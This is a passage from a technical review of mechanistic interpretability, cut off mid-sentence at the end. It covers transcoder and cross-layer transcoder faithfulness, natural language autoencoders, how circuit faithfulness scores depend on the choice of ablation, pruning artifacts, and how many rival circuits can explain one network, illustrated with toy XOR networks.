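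This is good evidence that neuron features correspond to something in the model. But it is a problem for the argument from superposition, because researchers introduced dictionaries when neurons seemed to be poor units. The other features may be partly arbitrary, since with one training method their encoder vectors stayed quite close to their random starting values (median cosine similarity 0.48).

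With another method, however, most of the active features moved well away from their starting values, and many that recurred between runs matched no neuron. Transcoders also represent some things more cleanly than neurons do. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for transcoder features and neurons that respond to particular two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the figure for neurons was close to zero. They are uncertain whether the model itself represents such phrases as units.

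The model built by Korznikov and colleagues allows a more direct check, because learned features can be compared with its few active neurons. They gave an SAE and a transcoder the correct numbers of total and active features. The average cosine similarity between a neuron's output vector and the nearest learned one was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. Learning from both a layer's input and its output helps, but the transcoder recovered the neurons only approximately, even under these favourable conditions.

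How much instability matters depends on whether the features are meant to describe a representation or a computation. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), a preliminary note from Anthropic, argues that features used to describe a representation are just a choice of coordinates for the activations. Two dictionaries can then both be correct, even if one is more convenient. But a transcoder also describes a computation, and it can produce the right outputs by the wrong steps. Mechanistic faithfulness is Olah's term for the requirement that its steps match the model's.

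### A transcoder with the wrong mechanism

Olah's toy network takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. It uses two neurons for each number:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

In the training data, each $x_i$ was either 0 or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these inputs learned almost exactly the network's own neurons. Olah then replaced a fraction of the inputs, 5% in one experiment, with copies of a single point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$. The transcoder now learned an additional feature, with the contribution

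$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

This feature recognises $p$ and outputs $p$. The network has no such mechanism, since it treats every number separately. But the network's own method requires three active features on this input, and the new feature is enough alone, so the sparsity penalty favours it. Olah found that such features appear when the data repeat a point often enough and the penalty is strong enough. A network that really had memorised $p$ might have a feature like this one, so the feature's presence doesn't show whether the transcoder is faithful.

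To see the difference, suppose that $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, and that no other feature is active near $p$. At $p$ itself, the feature correctly gives 1 for each of the first three numbers. If we lower the first number to 0.9, the network returns (0.9, 1, 1), while the transcoder returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The Jacobian, the table of derivatives of each output with respect to each input, records such differences. For the first three numbers, the network and the transcoder have these Jacobians near $p$:

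$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Olah proposed adding the sum of the squared differences between the entries to the training loss. In this example it is 6. Calculating every entry would be very expensive for a large model, but one can estimate the sum by multiplying both Jacobians by random vectors $v$ and averaging:

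$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2 \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}_v\,\|J_{\text{MLP}}v - J_{\text{TC}}v\|_2^2$$

With this addition the transcoder no longer learned the feature for $p$, although some of its other features were slightly wrong. Olah notes that a transcoder could circumvent this addition by using barely active features with large weights, which change the derivatives with little effect on sparsity. Matching the derivatives perfectly may not be desirable in a real model, because superposition adds many small derivatives that a good explanation should leave out.

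Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the transcoder's Jacobian with the MLP's in a late layer of Gemma 3 4B and found a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. The neuron features alone gave the same figure, and all the other features together gave about 0.05. So most of the dictionary helped little in capturing how the layer responds to small changes. The measurement doesn't cover larger interventions.

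We can apply the same idea to the XOR circuits by rebuilding them from ReLU units. Let Circuit 1 have $p = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)$, $q = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ and the output $p - 2q$. Let Circuit 2 have $r = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$, $s = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$ and the output $r + s = |a - b|$. Both still compute XOR on binary inputs. A transcoder trained to predict the output unit from the inputs would have identical training data for both circuits. The same training run would therefore produce the same features for both, and those features would misdescribe at least one of the circuits.

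The circuits do respond differently to small changes. If $b$ is 0 and we raise $a$ from 1 to 1.1, the output falls to 0.9 in Circuit 1 and rises to 1.1 in Circuit 2. Matching Jacobians could therefore help a transcoder distinguish them. But this works only because the two circuits give different outputs on non-binary inputs. Two routes that compute the same function for all numbers also have the same derivatives. For example, $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x$ equals the absolute value of $x$ everywhere, so a transcoder with a direct linear connection could use this formula in place of Olah's two neurons without a Jacobian penalty.

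### Two steps rewritten as one

Olah expects ordinary transcoders to diverge from the model only to a limited extent, because each must reproduce the output of a single layer. Similarly, two sorting programs that must have the same memory contents after every step probably use the same algorithm. Cross-layer transcoders weaken this constraint, since a feature in an early layer can supply the output of a later one.

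*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates the problem with a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

One of $e$ and $f$ is 1 if a and b differ, and one of $g$ and $h$ is 1 if c and d differ. The second layer has a single neuron, $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$, which is 1 only if both pairs differ. The residual stream stores each of these values in its own direction, so the correct two-step circuit is known.

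The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 inputs, with 32 features available in each layer. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, using eight features in the first layer and none in the second. Four of the eight each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final one. The other four detected cases in which a pair was equal. An ordinary transcoder for the second layer, trained on the same inputs, correctly read the four intermediate values.

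Intervening on $e$ reveals the mistake. For the inputs $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = 1$ and $d = -1$, the network has $e = g = 1$ and therefore $i = 1$. If we set $e$ to 0 between the layers, $i$ becomes 0. In the cross-layer transcoder, $i$ depends only on features that read $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, so setting $e$ to 0 does not change $i$.

The loss encourages this result because the penalty applies to all of a feature's decoder vectors joined end to end. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of $n$ layers, the joined vector has length $\sqrt n$. Writing to a second layer therefore multiplies the length by about 1.4, whereas using a separate feature for that layer would roughly double the penalty. Ameisen and colleagues had already acknowledged a similar risk: on one prompt, separate transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, but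 the cross-layer version did not show this interaction.

Real models show signs of the same problem. In GPT-2 Small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while separate transcoders had similar numbers across layers. The two methods also gave different accounts of how Gemma 2 2B completes a well-known software licence with the word "sell". Separate transcoders found a general feature for lists of present-tense verbs, and suppressing it made the model write "selling". The feature had a similar effect in a licence the researchers had invented. The cross-layer graph had no such feature and suggested that the model had memorised the text. The true circuit is unknown, so the separate transcoders may have added a step that the model doesn't take.

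One critic of the toy experiment asked for inputs on which the network and the transcoder give different outputs, arguing that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. One of the researchers replied that two models could multiply any two numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their outputs would match on every new input, but an explanation of how one works would be false of the other. A claim about a network's internal route has to describe the computation correctly as well as predict the outputs.

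The researchers suggested penalising each decoder vector separately, which would remove the reduced penalty for writing to many layers. They had not tested this, and someone who tried a version of it on Qwen 3 models saw little change in how activity was spread across the layers.

### Descriptions in place of features

A dictionary still leaves researchers to label its features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the dictionary with ordinary English. One copy of the language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation $h$ in place of a word and writes a short description $z$. A shortened copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training minimises

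$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot \mid h)}\,\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|_2^2$$

where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. This objective would accept any code that the reconstructor could decode. To get readable English, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of the preceding text, and later penalised the verbalizer for departing too far from that style. The finished systems recovered 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

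The researchers tried the method on Claude Opus 4.6 as it wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, the descriptions mentioned a rhyme on "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The model changed its rhyme as intended in about half of the attempts. The descriptions also contained false statements about the text, so the researchers recommend reading them for recurring themes and checking any conclusion by other means.

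Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction tests whether a description identifies an activation, not whether it correctly explains what the activation does. For the Texas feature, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both pick out Texas. Only the first phrase indicates how the model gets from Dallas to Austin, but both would score the same if the reconstructor recovered only the idea of Texas. A false account of the activation's role would also score as well as a true one if it led the reconstructor to produce the same reconstruction.

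Šekrst and Geld argue that the mouse experiment, in which changing the description changed the poem, does not answer this. The edited words selected a different activation, they say, and it took an intervention on the model to find out what that activation did. They also reinterpret a test in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from the descriptions. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction most, but deleting false claims on a related topic did more harm than deleting unrelated ones, as we would expect if the reconstructor relies on closeness of topic. All of these claims were about the text, so the test provides no evidence on claims about the model's reasoning.

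Other results support the distinction. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an independently developed system whose descriptions identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, even though simple linear probes classified the same activations better. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that, in artificial settings where the truth was known, verbalizers and reconstructors developed private codes, in which reconstruction depended on false statements. The objective therefore permits such codes, though released systems may not use them.

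The descriptions can still contain useful information. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked the model Qwen3-8B to identify people's native language from essays they had written in English. It usually did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essays. But as the autoencoder was trained for longer, reconstruction kept improving while performance on some other tests declined. In one of these tests, the model had to answer mathematics problems immediately, and a judge checked whether the description of its activations mentioned a plausible method. Even a high score would be weak evidence about the route, because a plausible method may not be the one the model used.

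Bazzani and Mossing also rewarded true claims and penalised false ones near the end of training, which made the descriptions considerably more accurate about the text. Doing the same for claims about internal steps would require someone to know the steps already. A verbalizer given only the output unit's value would receive the same activation from Circuit 1 and Circuit 2. The description "exactly one input is on, since OR is true and AND is false" would therefore get the same reconstruction score for both, although only Circuit 1 reaches its answer that way.

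## What circuit faithfulness scores measure

Saying that a circuit carries out a behaviour means that the rest of the network doesn't matter for it. Researchers test this by disabling the rest and checking whether the behaviour survives, which gives a faithfulness score. A high score might show only that the circuit gives the same answers as the model, though many researchers treat it as evidence that the circuit is how the model itself reaches those answers.

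### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 Small continues "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary", a task called indirect object identification (IOI). They explained it with a circuit of 26 attention heads and judged the circuit by three criteria. Let $F(X)$ be the model's average preference for the right name over the wrong one when only the components in the set $X$ work normally. With $M$ for the full model and $C$ for the circuit, the criteria are:

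$$\text{faithfulness:} \quad |F(M) - F(C)| \text{ is small}$$

$$\text{completeness:} \quad |F(M \setminus K) - F(C \setminus K)| \text{ is small for every } K \subseteq C$$

$$\text{minimality:} \quad \text{for every } v \in C, \ |F(C \setminus K) - F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))| \text{ is large for some } K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\}$$

Completeness requires the circuit and the model to behave the same way when the same components are removed from both. Minimality requires that removing any component changes the circuit's behavior, at least when some of the others are already gone. As *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* points out, faithfulness takes a single measurement, while the other two involve a search over subsets of components. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so nobody checks them all.

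Researchers usually report faithfulness as a fraction. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the chosen measure of performance and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, with everything ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit performs as well as the model, and 0 means that it does no better than the empty circuit. The score can also fall outside this range.

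We can calculate the faithfulness score for Circuit 1, whose output switches on when p − q reaches 1. Suppose a proposed circuit includes p (a OR b) but leaves out q (a AND b). We measure performance by the share of the four inputs that the network gets right, which is 1 for the whole network and 0.5 for the empty circuit. If we ablate q by setting it to zero, the output copies p and is wrong only for (1, 1), so the share is 0.75. The score is then (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.5, though other ablations give other scores.

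| Ablation of q | Value of q | Share of inputs right | Faithfulness of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Value on a random input | 1 in a quarter of cases | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Mean | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |

With mean ablation, p − q never gets above 0.75, so the output stays off. The score also depends on how we measure performance. If we instead take the average of p − q when the right answer is 1 and subtract its average when the right answer is 0, the score is 0.5 for all three ablations.

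The circuit containing p and q has a faithfulness of 1 in its network, and so does the circuit containing r and s in the other network. The test disables only the parts outside the circuit, so the score doesn't depend on what the remaining parts compute, as long as the output is right.

Testing for completeness can reveal a second route. If one network contains both circuits in parallel, and its final unit switches on when either circuit's output is on, Circuit 1 is still perfectly faithful and minimal. But if we set p to zero, Circuit 1 alone gets half the inputs right, while the full network uses Circuit 2 to get them all right. If we set q to zero instead, Circuit 1 and the full network both get three quarters right, so a researcher who tried only q would miss the second route.

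### Backup components

Wang and colleagues similarly found that backup heads in GPT-2 Small take over when the main heads are ablated. McGrath and colleagues later described the Hydra effect, in which layers after an ablated one compensate for its removal.

This self-repair distorts the results of ablation. Removing a main head may reduce performance only slightly, which makes the head look unimportant. Removing it together with its backups may reduce performance by much more than the sum of their separate effects. A backup may also contribute little until the main head is removed, in which case ablation measures a network that works differently from the one that produced the original answer.

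The usual faithfulness test ablates everything outside the circuit, so it doesn't detect backups that researchers left out. Algorithms that remove connections one at a time can also miss backups. If either of two routes is enough on its own, the one the algorithm happens to damage first will look dispensable, and only the other will end up in the circuit.

### What the ablation leaves in place

Wang and colleagues reported that the IOI circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference, the gap between its scores for the two names. To measure this, they replaced the activations outside the circuit with averages over sentences with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for".

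Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, varied the details of this test. The score rose substantially when they ablated individual connections instead of whole heads. It fell when they used values from single sentences instead of averages, and when they ignored the token positions the circuit specified. Wang and colleagues had defined their circuit by connections at particular positions, so ablating connections at those positions is the closest test of their hypothesis. The median score on that test was well over 100%, which means the circuit usually favored the right name by a larger margin than the model did. The circuit therefore did not match the model, although a score that high can look like success.

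The score also depends on whether logit differences are averaged before or after comparing the circuit with the model. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both, a score of 100%. Scoring each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, an average of 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found that the other order gave substantially higher scores, with a few prompts scoring in the tens of thousands of percent. So the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, because the differences cancelled out. Similar cancellation lets false hypotheses pass causal scrubbing.

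Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly defines the task, so these differences are not measurement errors that a correct ablation would remove. They studied a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program, so its workings were certain. At each position in a text, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Setting this connection to zero destroys that information, but replacing its value with one from another input changes nothing. The connection therefore belongs in the circuit under the first ablation but not under the second.

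Earlier researchers had tested three circuit-finding algorithms on this model. All three replaced values with those from other inputs, but the researchers compared the results with the circuit that zero ablation requires, and the algorithms seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to work on connections, then compared the results of all three with the circuit for the type of ablation the algorithms used. All three recovered that circuit perfectly.

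The same choice arises for IOI. Zero ablation should give a circuit that includes whatever makes the model produce a name at all. Ablation with averages over similar sentences preserves that information, so it shows only how the model chooses between names. A faithfulness score therefore depends on which contrast between inputs the researcher chooses.

### Neurons that matter but hardly vary

Harding's requirement that a representation carry information rules out any component that holds the same value on every input, even if the network needs it. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, may have found such components. In this small, single-author study, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two lettered options. Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons by how much zeroing them hurt the answer. Zeroing all 12 reduced the model's margin (the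 logit of the right letter minus that of the wrong one) by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons hardly changed it.

The neurons passed other common checks. Their separate effects added up almost exactly to the effect of the group, and zeroing the same group on ten new questions cut the margin by 24%. But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, the margin changed by about 1% or less. The activations had a typical size of 2.53 and typically differed from their average by only 0.12. So there was no evidence that the neurons carried anything, such as "Paris", that was specific to a question.

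The selected neurons might still carry content that all the questions share, such as "the answer is a letter", because swapping values between these questions would preserve it. The selection also made this outcome more likely, because zeroing a neuron with a large activation is a big change even if that activation never varies.

Replacement did matter in another experiment, on three slightly larger models. Yavuz asked two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" (Scar), and again chose neurons by how much damage zeroing them did. In Qwen3-1.7B, replacing the neurons' values with those from an unrelated question lowered the margin about as much as zeroing them, so what the neurons held depended on the question.

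Yavuz also tried to produce a particular wrong answer. Copying the values of 12 neurons from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" changed the answer to Simba, and similar substitutions worked for most of the other questions. But values from unrelated questions also lowered the margin considerably, so part of the effect was disruption, which doesn't require the neurons to represent Simba.

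### Circuits that pruning creates

High faithfulness is weaker evidence when an algorithm has searched for the circuit that scores best. In 2025, Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which only a small fraction of the weights were nonzero, then pruned each model to the few nodes needed for a narrow task, hoping to get circuits simple enough to understand. A researcher who repeated the work on small models found that weight-sparse models usually gave smaller circuits than ordinary ones at the same level of performance. The circuits looked interpretable, but several tests suggested that they did not reflect what the original models computed.

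One test used a nonsense task, in which the model had to write "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. There was no reason to expect the model to contain a mechanism for this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with over 95% accuracy. The ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes, so the nonsense task was harder.

The pruned circuits could also work differently from the models they came from. In the circuit for "he" and "she", one attention head gave equal weight to every token, whereas in the full model it concentrated on the name. The circuit did not need that focus because its remaining nodes responded almost only to names. In another circuit, a node distinguished questions from statements, but it did not do so in the full model. Someone who labelled that node by studying the circuit would be wrong about its content in the full model.

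The clearest failure came from sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person named. The researcher pruned on sentences in which the two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't fit the second name. The full model can't have been relying on that shortcut, because it was right about 81% of the time when both names had the same gender. Yet many of the 77 pruning runs that succeeded on the original sentences gave circuits that were almost always wrong on the same-gender ones.

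Part of the explanation may be the normalisation step before a transformer's output, which rescales activations to a standard size. Pruning makes the activations smaller, so this step amplifies them more, and a few nodes with small contributions can then determine the answer. When the researcher fixed the scale at its value in the full model, the circuits had to be much larger to perform as well. These larger circuits generalised better in one model but worse in another.

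The researcher had also chosen zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, and later suspected that mean ablation would have been more faithful. Another researcher, discussing the work, suggested a more general cause, which is that an algorithm choosing among thousands of nodes can find a set to delete whose effects cancel in a way that produces the right answer. A stricter test would ablate subsets of the supposedly unimportant nodes, chosen either at random or to do damage. Like the stricter version of causal scrubbing, this test would have to allow for random interference.

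These results concern the pruning method and don't show that training with sparse weights is a mistake. The search favored small circuits that gave the right outputs, but the circuit the model actually used was not always the smallest. The transcoder similarly learned an extra feature because doing so gave a sparser explanation.

### One mechanism or two

Researchers often speak of "the" circuit for a task, which assumes that a network performs the task by one mechanism, or nearly one, that has a privileged place in its structure. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls this assumption the functional anisotropy hypothesis. If a search returns two different circuits for the same task, either the network has two mechanisms or both circuits are descriptions of the same one.

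In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found evidence that different circuits can describe the same mechanism. In their main task, the model had to copy from a sequence of random words. After "A B C D", some other words and then "A B C", it should predict "D". They drew the words from one of four bands of frequency in the training data, or from a mixture of the bands. In five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, they replaced each connection's value with its value from a corrupted prompt, and removed the connection if the output barely changed. Repeating this with fresh data gave 75 circuits.

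The circuits looked specialised. In four of the five models, circuits for rarer words were larger, and circuits for the same frequency band resembled each other slightly more than circuits for different bands. In the largest model, two circuits for the same band shared an average of 38.5% of their combined connections, compared with 36.6% for different bands.

To test for real specialisation, Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all the conditions and added those found for only one band. They compared the improvement on that band with the improvement on the others:

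$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain in accuracy on the other conditions}}{\text{gain in accuracy on the same band}}$$

Connections that helped only their own band would score 0, but the actual scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.97. In the largest model, for example, the added connections raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 elsewhere. In every model except the smallest, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered 99% of the missing accuracy. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

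These differences depend on testing connections individually. Most earlier researchers kept every outgoing connection of a selected component, including those the search had rejected. Keeping them all raised the accuracy of the common core by 0.22 to 0.85, which would have made an incomplete circuit seem nearly faithful.

A negative result means little unless the test could have come out positive, so Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to use two different routes. The models learned to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. In six models, disabling the attention heads in the layers after the first damaged copying but not recall from the table, while disabling the MLPs in those layers did the opposite. The connections specific to one route gave no benefit on the other (transfer efficiency −0.06). The method can therefore detect routes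 that differ this much, though it might miss subtler differences in a large model.

They also swapped activations between frequency bands, and in all but the smallest model at least 94% of swaps had the expected effect. This is weaker evidence about the route because the swaps worked best in late layers, at the position where the model was about to write its answer and may already have computed it. The output units of Circuit 1 and Circuit 2 also passed a swap test of this kind.

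Rai and colleagues found the opposite problem, in which what looked like one circuit contained two mechanisms. They searched for a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B using a mix of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions, at least as good as that of circuits found for each task separately. But the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box questions, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. About 15% of the mixed circuit's connections came only from the addition circuit and 55% only from the box circuit, so the search had mostly joined two separate mechanisms.

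They then looked for the same thing within single tasks, using variants that differed in wording, complexity or subject matter. For each pair of variants, they checked whether the circuit for one remained faithful on the other. The table adds up the results for three models.

| Task | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | No transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
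| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The seven pairs without transfer are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. The one-way cases are harder to interpret, because one mechanism may include the other, or the two may overlap. Makou and colleagues also found that circuits for rare words worked better on common words than the reverse, but they attributed this to circuit size. Size doesn't explain the results of Rai and colleagues, who gave all their circuits the same share of the model's connections.

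Rai and colleagues also tried to find the mechanisms without knowing the variants, by grouping examples by the connections that mattered for each. In the seven pairs without transfer, the groups largely separated the two variants. But the resulting circuits split clearly in the same way in only four pairs, and random groups showed a boundary in two. For the other pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping.

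The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Makou and colleagues changed how common the words were but kept the task the same. Rai and colleagues changed the structure of the prompts, for instance by adding a third person or asking about the eighth object instead of the first. On sequence completion, which is close to the copying task, all of their pairs transferred both ways.

Neither structural differences alone nor high faithfulness therefore shows whether there is one mechanism or two. Transfer is better evidence. The evidence is stronger still when one ablation damages the first behaviour but preserves the second, and another does the reverse, as in the models with two cues.

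This works only if the mechanisms handle different inputs. In the network with both XOR circuits side by side, each circuit handles every input, so both transfer perfectly. To find two routes there, we would have to disable each circuit separately and then both together. The network stays correct when either circuit is disabled and fails only when both are.

In the copying task, removing any one of the 75 circuits from the full model left it with an accuracy of at most 0.44%. This suggests the circuits relied on shared parts and were not independent routes. But Makou and colleagues don't rule out redundant routes, and they say that establishing them would require ablating several circuits. Shared parts less obviously explain why two IOI circuits in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* both had perfect accuracy, since they overlapped by only 4.1%.

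Two circuits can have exactly the same connections and still compute by different routes. In both Circuit 1 and Circuit 2, two inputs feed two hidden units, which both feed the output, and each circuit is perfectly faithful to its own network. To tell them apart, we have to test what the hidden units compute, as the swaps of p and r did.

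## Whether the criteria single out one explanation

Circuit 1 and Circuit 2 belong to different networks, so each can have its own correct explanation. The problem is harder when several explanations of a single network all pass the tests. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available observations could determine its value uniquely. If we can measure only the sum of two numbers, for example, the numbers are not identifiable. A sum of 7 could come from 3 and 4 or from 2 and 5, and measuring it again won't help. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that satisfies the stated criteria.

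*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes ordinary statistical error from the problem of incompatible explanations that fit equally well. The title refers to a demonstration in which neuroscientists showed a dead salmon photographs of people, and a standard analysis of its brain scans found apparently significant responses. The paper reports a similar result for a version of BERT with random weights: a simple probe trained on its activations still had some success in telling positive sentences from negative ones. Comparing a trained network with a random one can expose false findings like this, and more data can reduce the variation between runs, but neither helps to choose between explanations that fit equally well.

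### An exhaustive search

A search for circuits usually returns only one, so researchers seldom know how many others would have met the criteria. Méloux and colleagues trained MLPs small enough to list all the candidates. The MLPs computed Boolean functions such as XOR, and the researchers looked for explanations in the form of logic gates.

They followed two strategies. One starts with the "where" by finding a circuit that gives the right output for every input, then looking for interpretations that treat the activations as binary values and the neurons as gates. The other starts with the "what" by writing down an algorithm, then searching for groups of neurons that behave like the algorithm's variables under interchange interventions. Each strategy can fail to give a unique answer at two points. The table shows the results for one network trained on XOR.

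| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Is there only one circuit? | 85 perfect circuits |
| Does a given circuit have only one interpretation? | 535.8 interpretations per circuit on average |
| Does only one algorithm align with the network? | Two algorithms had perfect mappings |
| Does a given algorithm have only one location? | 159 perfect minimal mappings across the two algorithms |

A perfect circuit makes no errors, and a perfect mapping has an IIA of 1. A minimal mapping uses no neurons it could do without. The first two rows together give about 45,500 combinations of circuit and interpretation for a function with four possible inputs. The last row implies that at least one of the two algorithms has 80 or more locations. The second strategy gave far fewer explanations, but its result is more worrying because these explanations had already passed a test based on interventions.

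Méloux and colleagues found more explanations in larger networks and fewer when they trained one network on several functions at once. They also found 3,209 circuits in part of a network that classifies digits, so the problem isn't limited to XOR.

The workshop paper *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* studied when equivalent circuits arise in small networks trained on Boolean tasks. Larger hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage sparsity, such as a penalty on the size of the weights, were only weakly related to uniqueness. On simpler tasks, the networks collapsed to one causal pathway but contained increasingly redundant circuits, so a network with many circuits may not have many mechanisms.

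### Where the rivals come from

When we swapped values in the XOR circuits by hand, we could separate the two routes because we had already decided which unit should stand for OR and which for AND, and because the units took only the values 0 and 1. We have more freedom when we search a trained network, since we can leave out any neurons and choose where to divide a neuron's activations into "on" and "off".

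Spare neurons alone can produce many circuits. Suppose we give Circuit 1 $k$ copies of p, and let the output unit switch on when

$$p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_k - kq \ge 1$$

As long as we keep at least one copy, we can set any of the others to zero and the output is still right for all four inputs. When one input is on, at least one copy is on and q is off, so the sum reaches 1. When both inputs are on, q subtracts at least as much as the copies add. There are therefore $2^k - 1$ perfect circuits, which means seven for three copies and 1,023 for ten. They all compute XOR from OR and AND, so someone who cares only about the algorithm can ignore the differences.

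The rivals are more serious if the network contains both circuits in parallel and its final unit switches on when either circuit's output does. Of the 16 ways to keep or delete the four hidden units, six give a perfect circuit:

| Hidden units kept | Route or routes that can switch the output on |
|---|---|
| p, q | Circuit 1 |
| r, s | Circuit 2 |
| q, r, s | Circuit 2 |
| p, q, r | Circuit 1, with part of Circuit 2 |
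| p, q, s | Circuit 1, with part of Circuit 2 |
| p, q, r, s | both |

Someone who finds only the first row will conclude that the network computes XOR from OR and AND, while someone who finds only the second will conclude that it checks for "only a" and "only b". Both have found a real part of the network, but either would be wrong to claim that it is the only mechanism.

A single circuit can also have several interpretations, because a unit's meaning can depend on where we set the threshold for "on". In the version of Circuit 1 built from ReLU units, $p = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)$ is 0 when neither input is on, 1 when one is, and 2 when both are. With a threshold of 0.5, p means OR, and with a threshold of 1.5, it means AND. The other unit, $q = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$, means AND. If p also meant AND, no gate could compute XOR from p and q, so p must mean OR.

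If we add a second unit, p′, identical to p, and split p's role equally between them, we can read both as OR, or either one as OR and the other as AND, which gives three readings. If we also allow "on" and "off" to be swapped in any of the three hidden units, there are 24. For each of these, only three of the eight combinations of hidden values ever occur. The output gate can take any value on the other five and still fit, so there are $2^5 = 32$ possible gates for each reading and 768 interpretations in total.

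Many of these differences are trivial, so the explanations in a large count are not all equally different from one another. Exchanging "on" and "off" only changes the notation. The choice of output gate matters more, because it affects what we should predict the network would do if we forced its hidden units into one of the missing combinations. The choice between OR and AND concerns the content attributed to a unit, but neither may be right if the unit represents how many inputs are on.

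### Rival circuits in a language model

The two circuits described earlier for indirect object identification in GPT-2 shared only 4.1% of their combined connections. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* found them by penalizing the second search for using connections from the first circuit, which pushed it toward a different way to get the same answers. In a series of 20 such searches, the average circuit had about 930 connections and an accuracy of 99.6%. Of the 7,382 connections that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all 20.

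The paper concludes that no connection is indispensable, even among those 11, and that models support a task by many competing mechanisms. Alone, the 11 gave an accuracy of over 90%, and just three of them gave 86.7%. The three form a chain from the input through the first MLP and an attention head in the eleventh layer to the output. Deleting any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher. Removing all three from circuits already found lowered the circuits' average accuracy to 52.3%, close to guessing. Searches that excluded the three from the start found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. But treating the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks made it possible to find good circuits without the three.

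The paper's theoretical argument suggests that such rivals are easy to find. If the effects of connections on the answer roughly add up, a circuit $C$ produces the score

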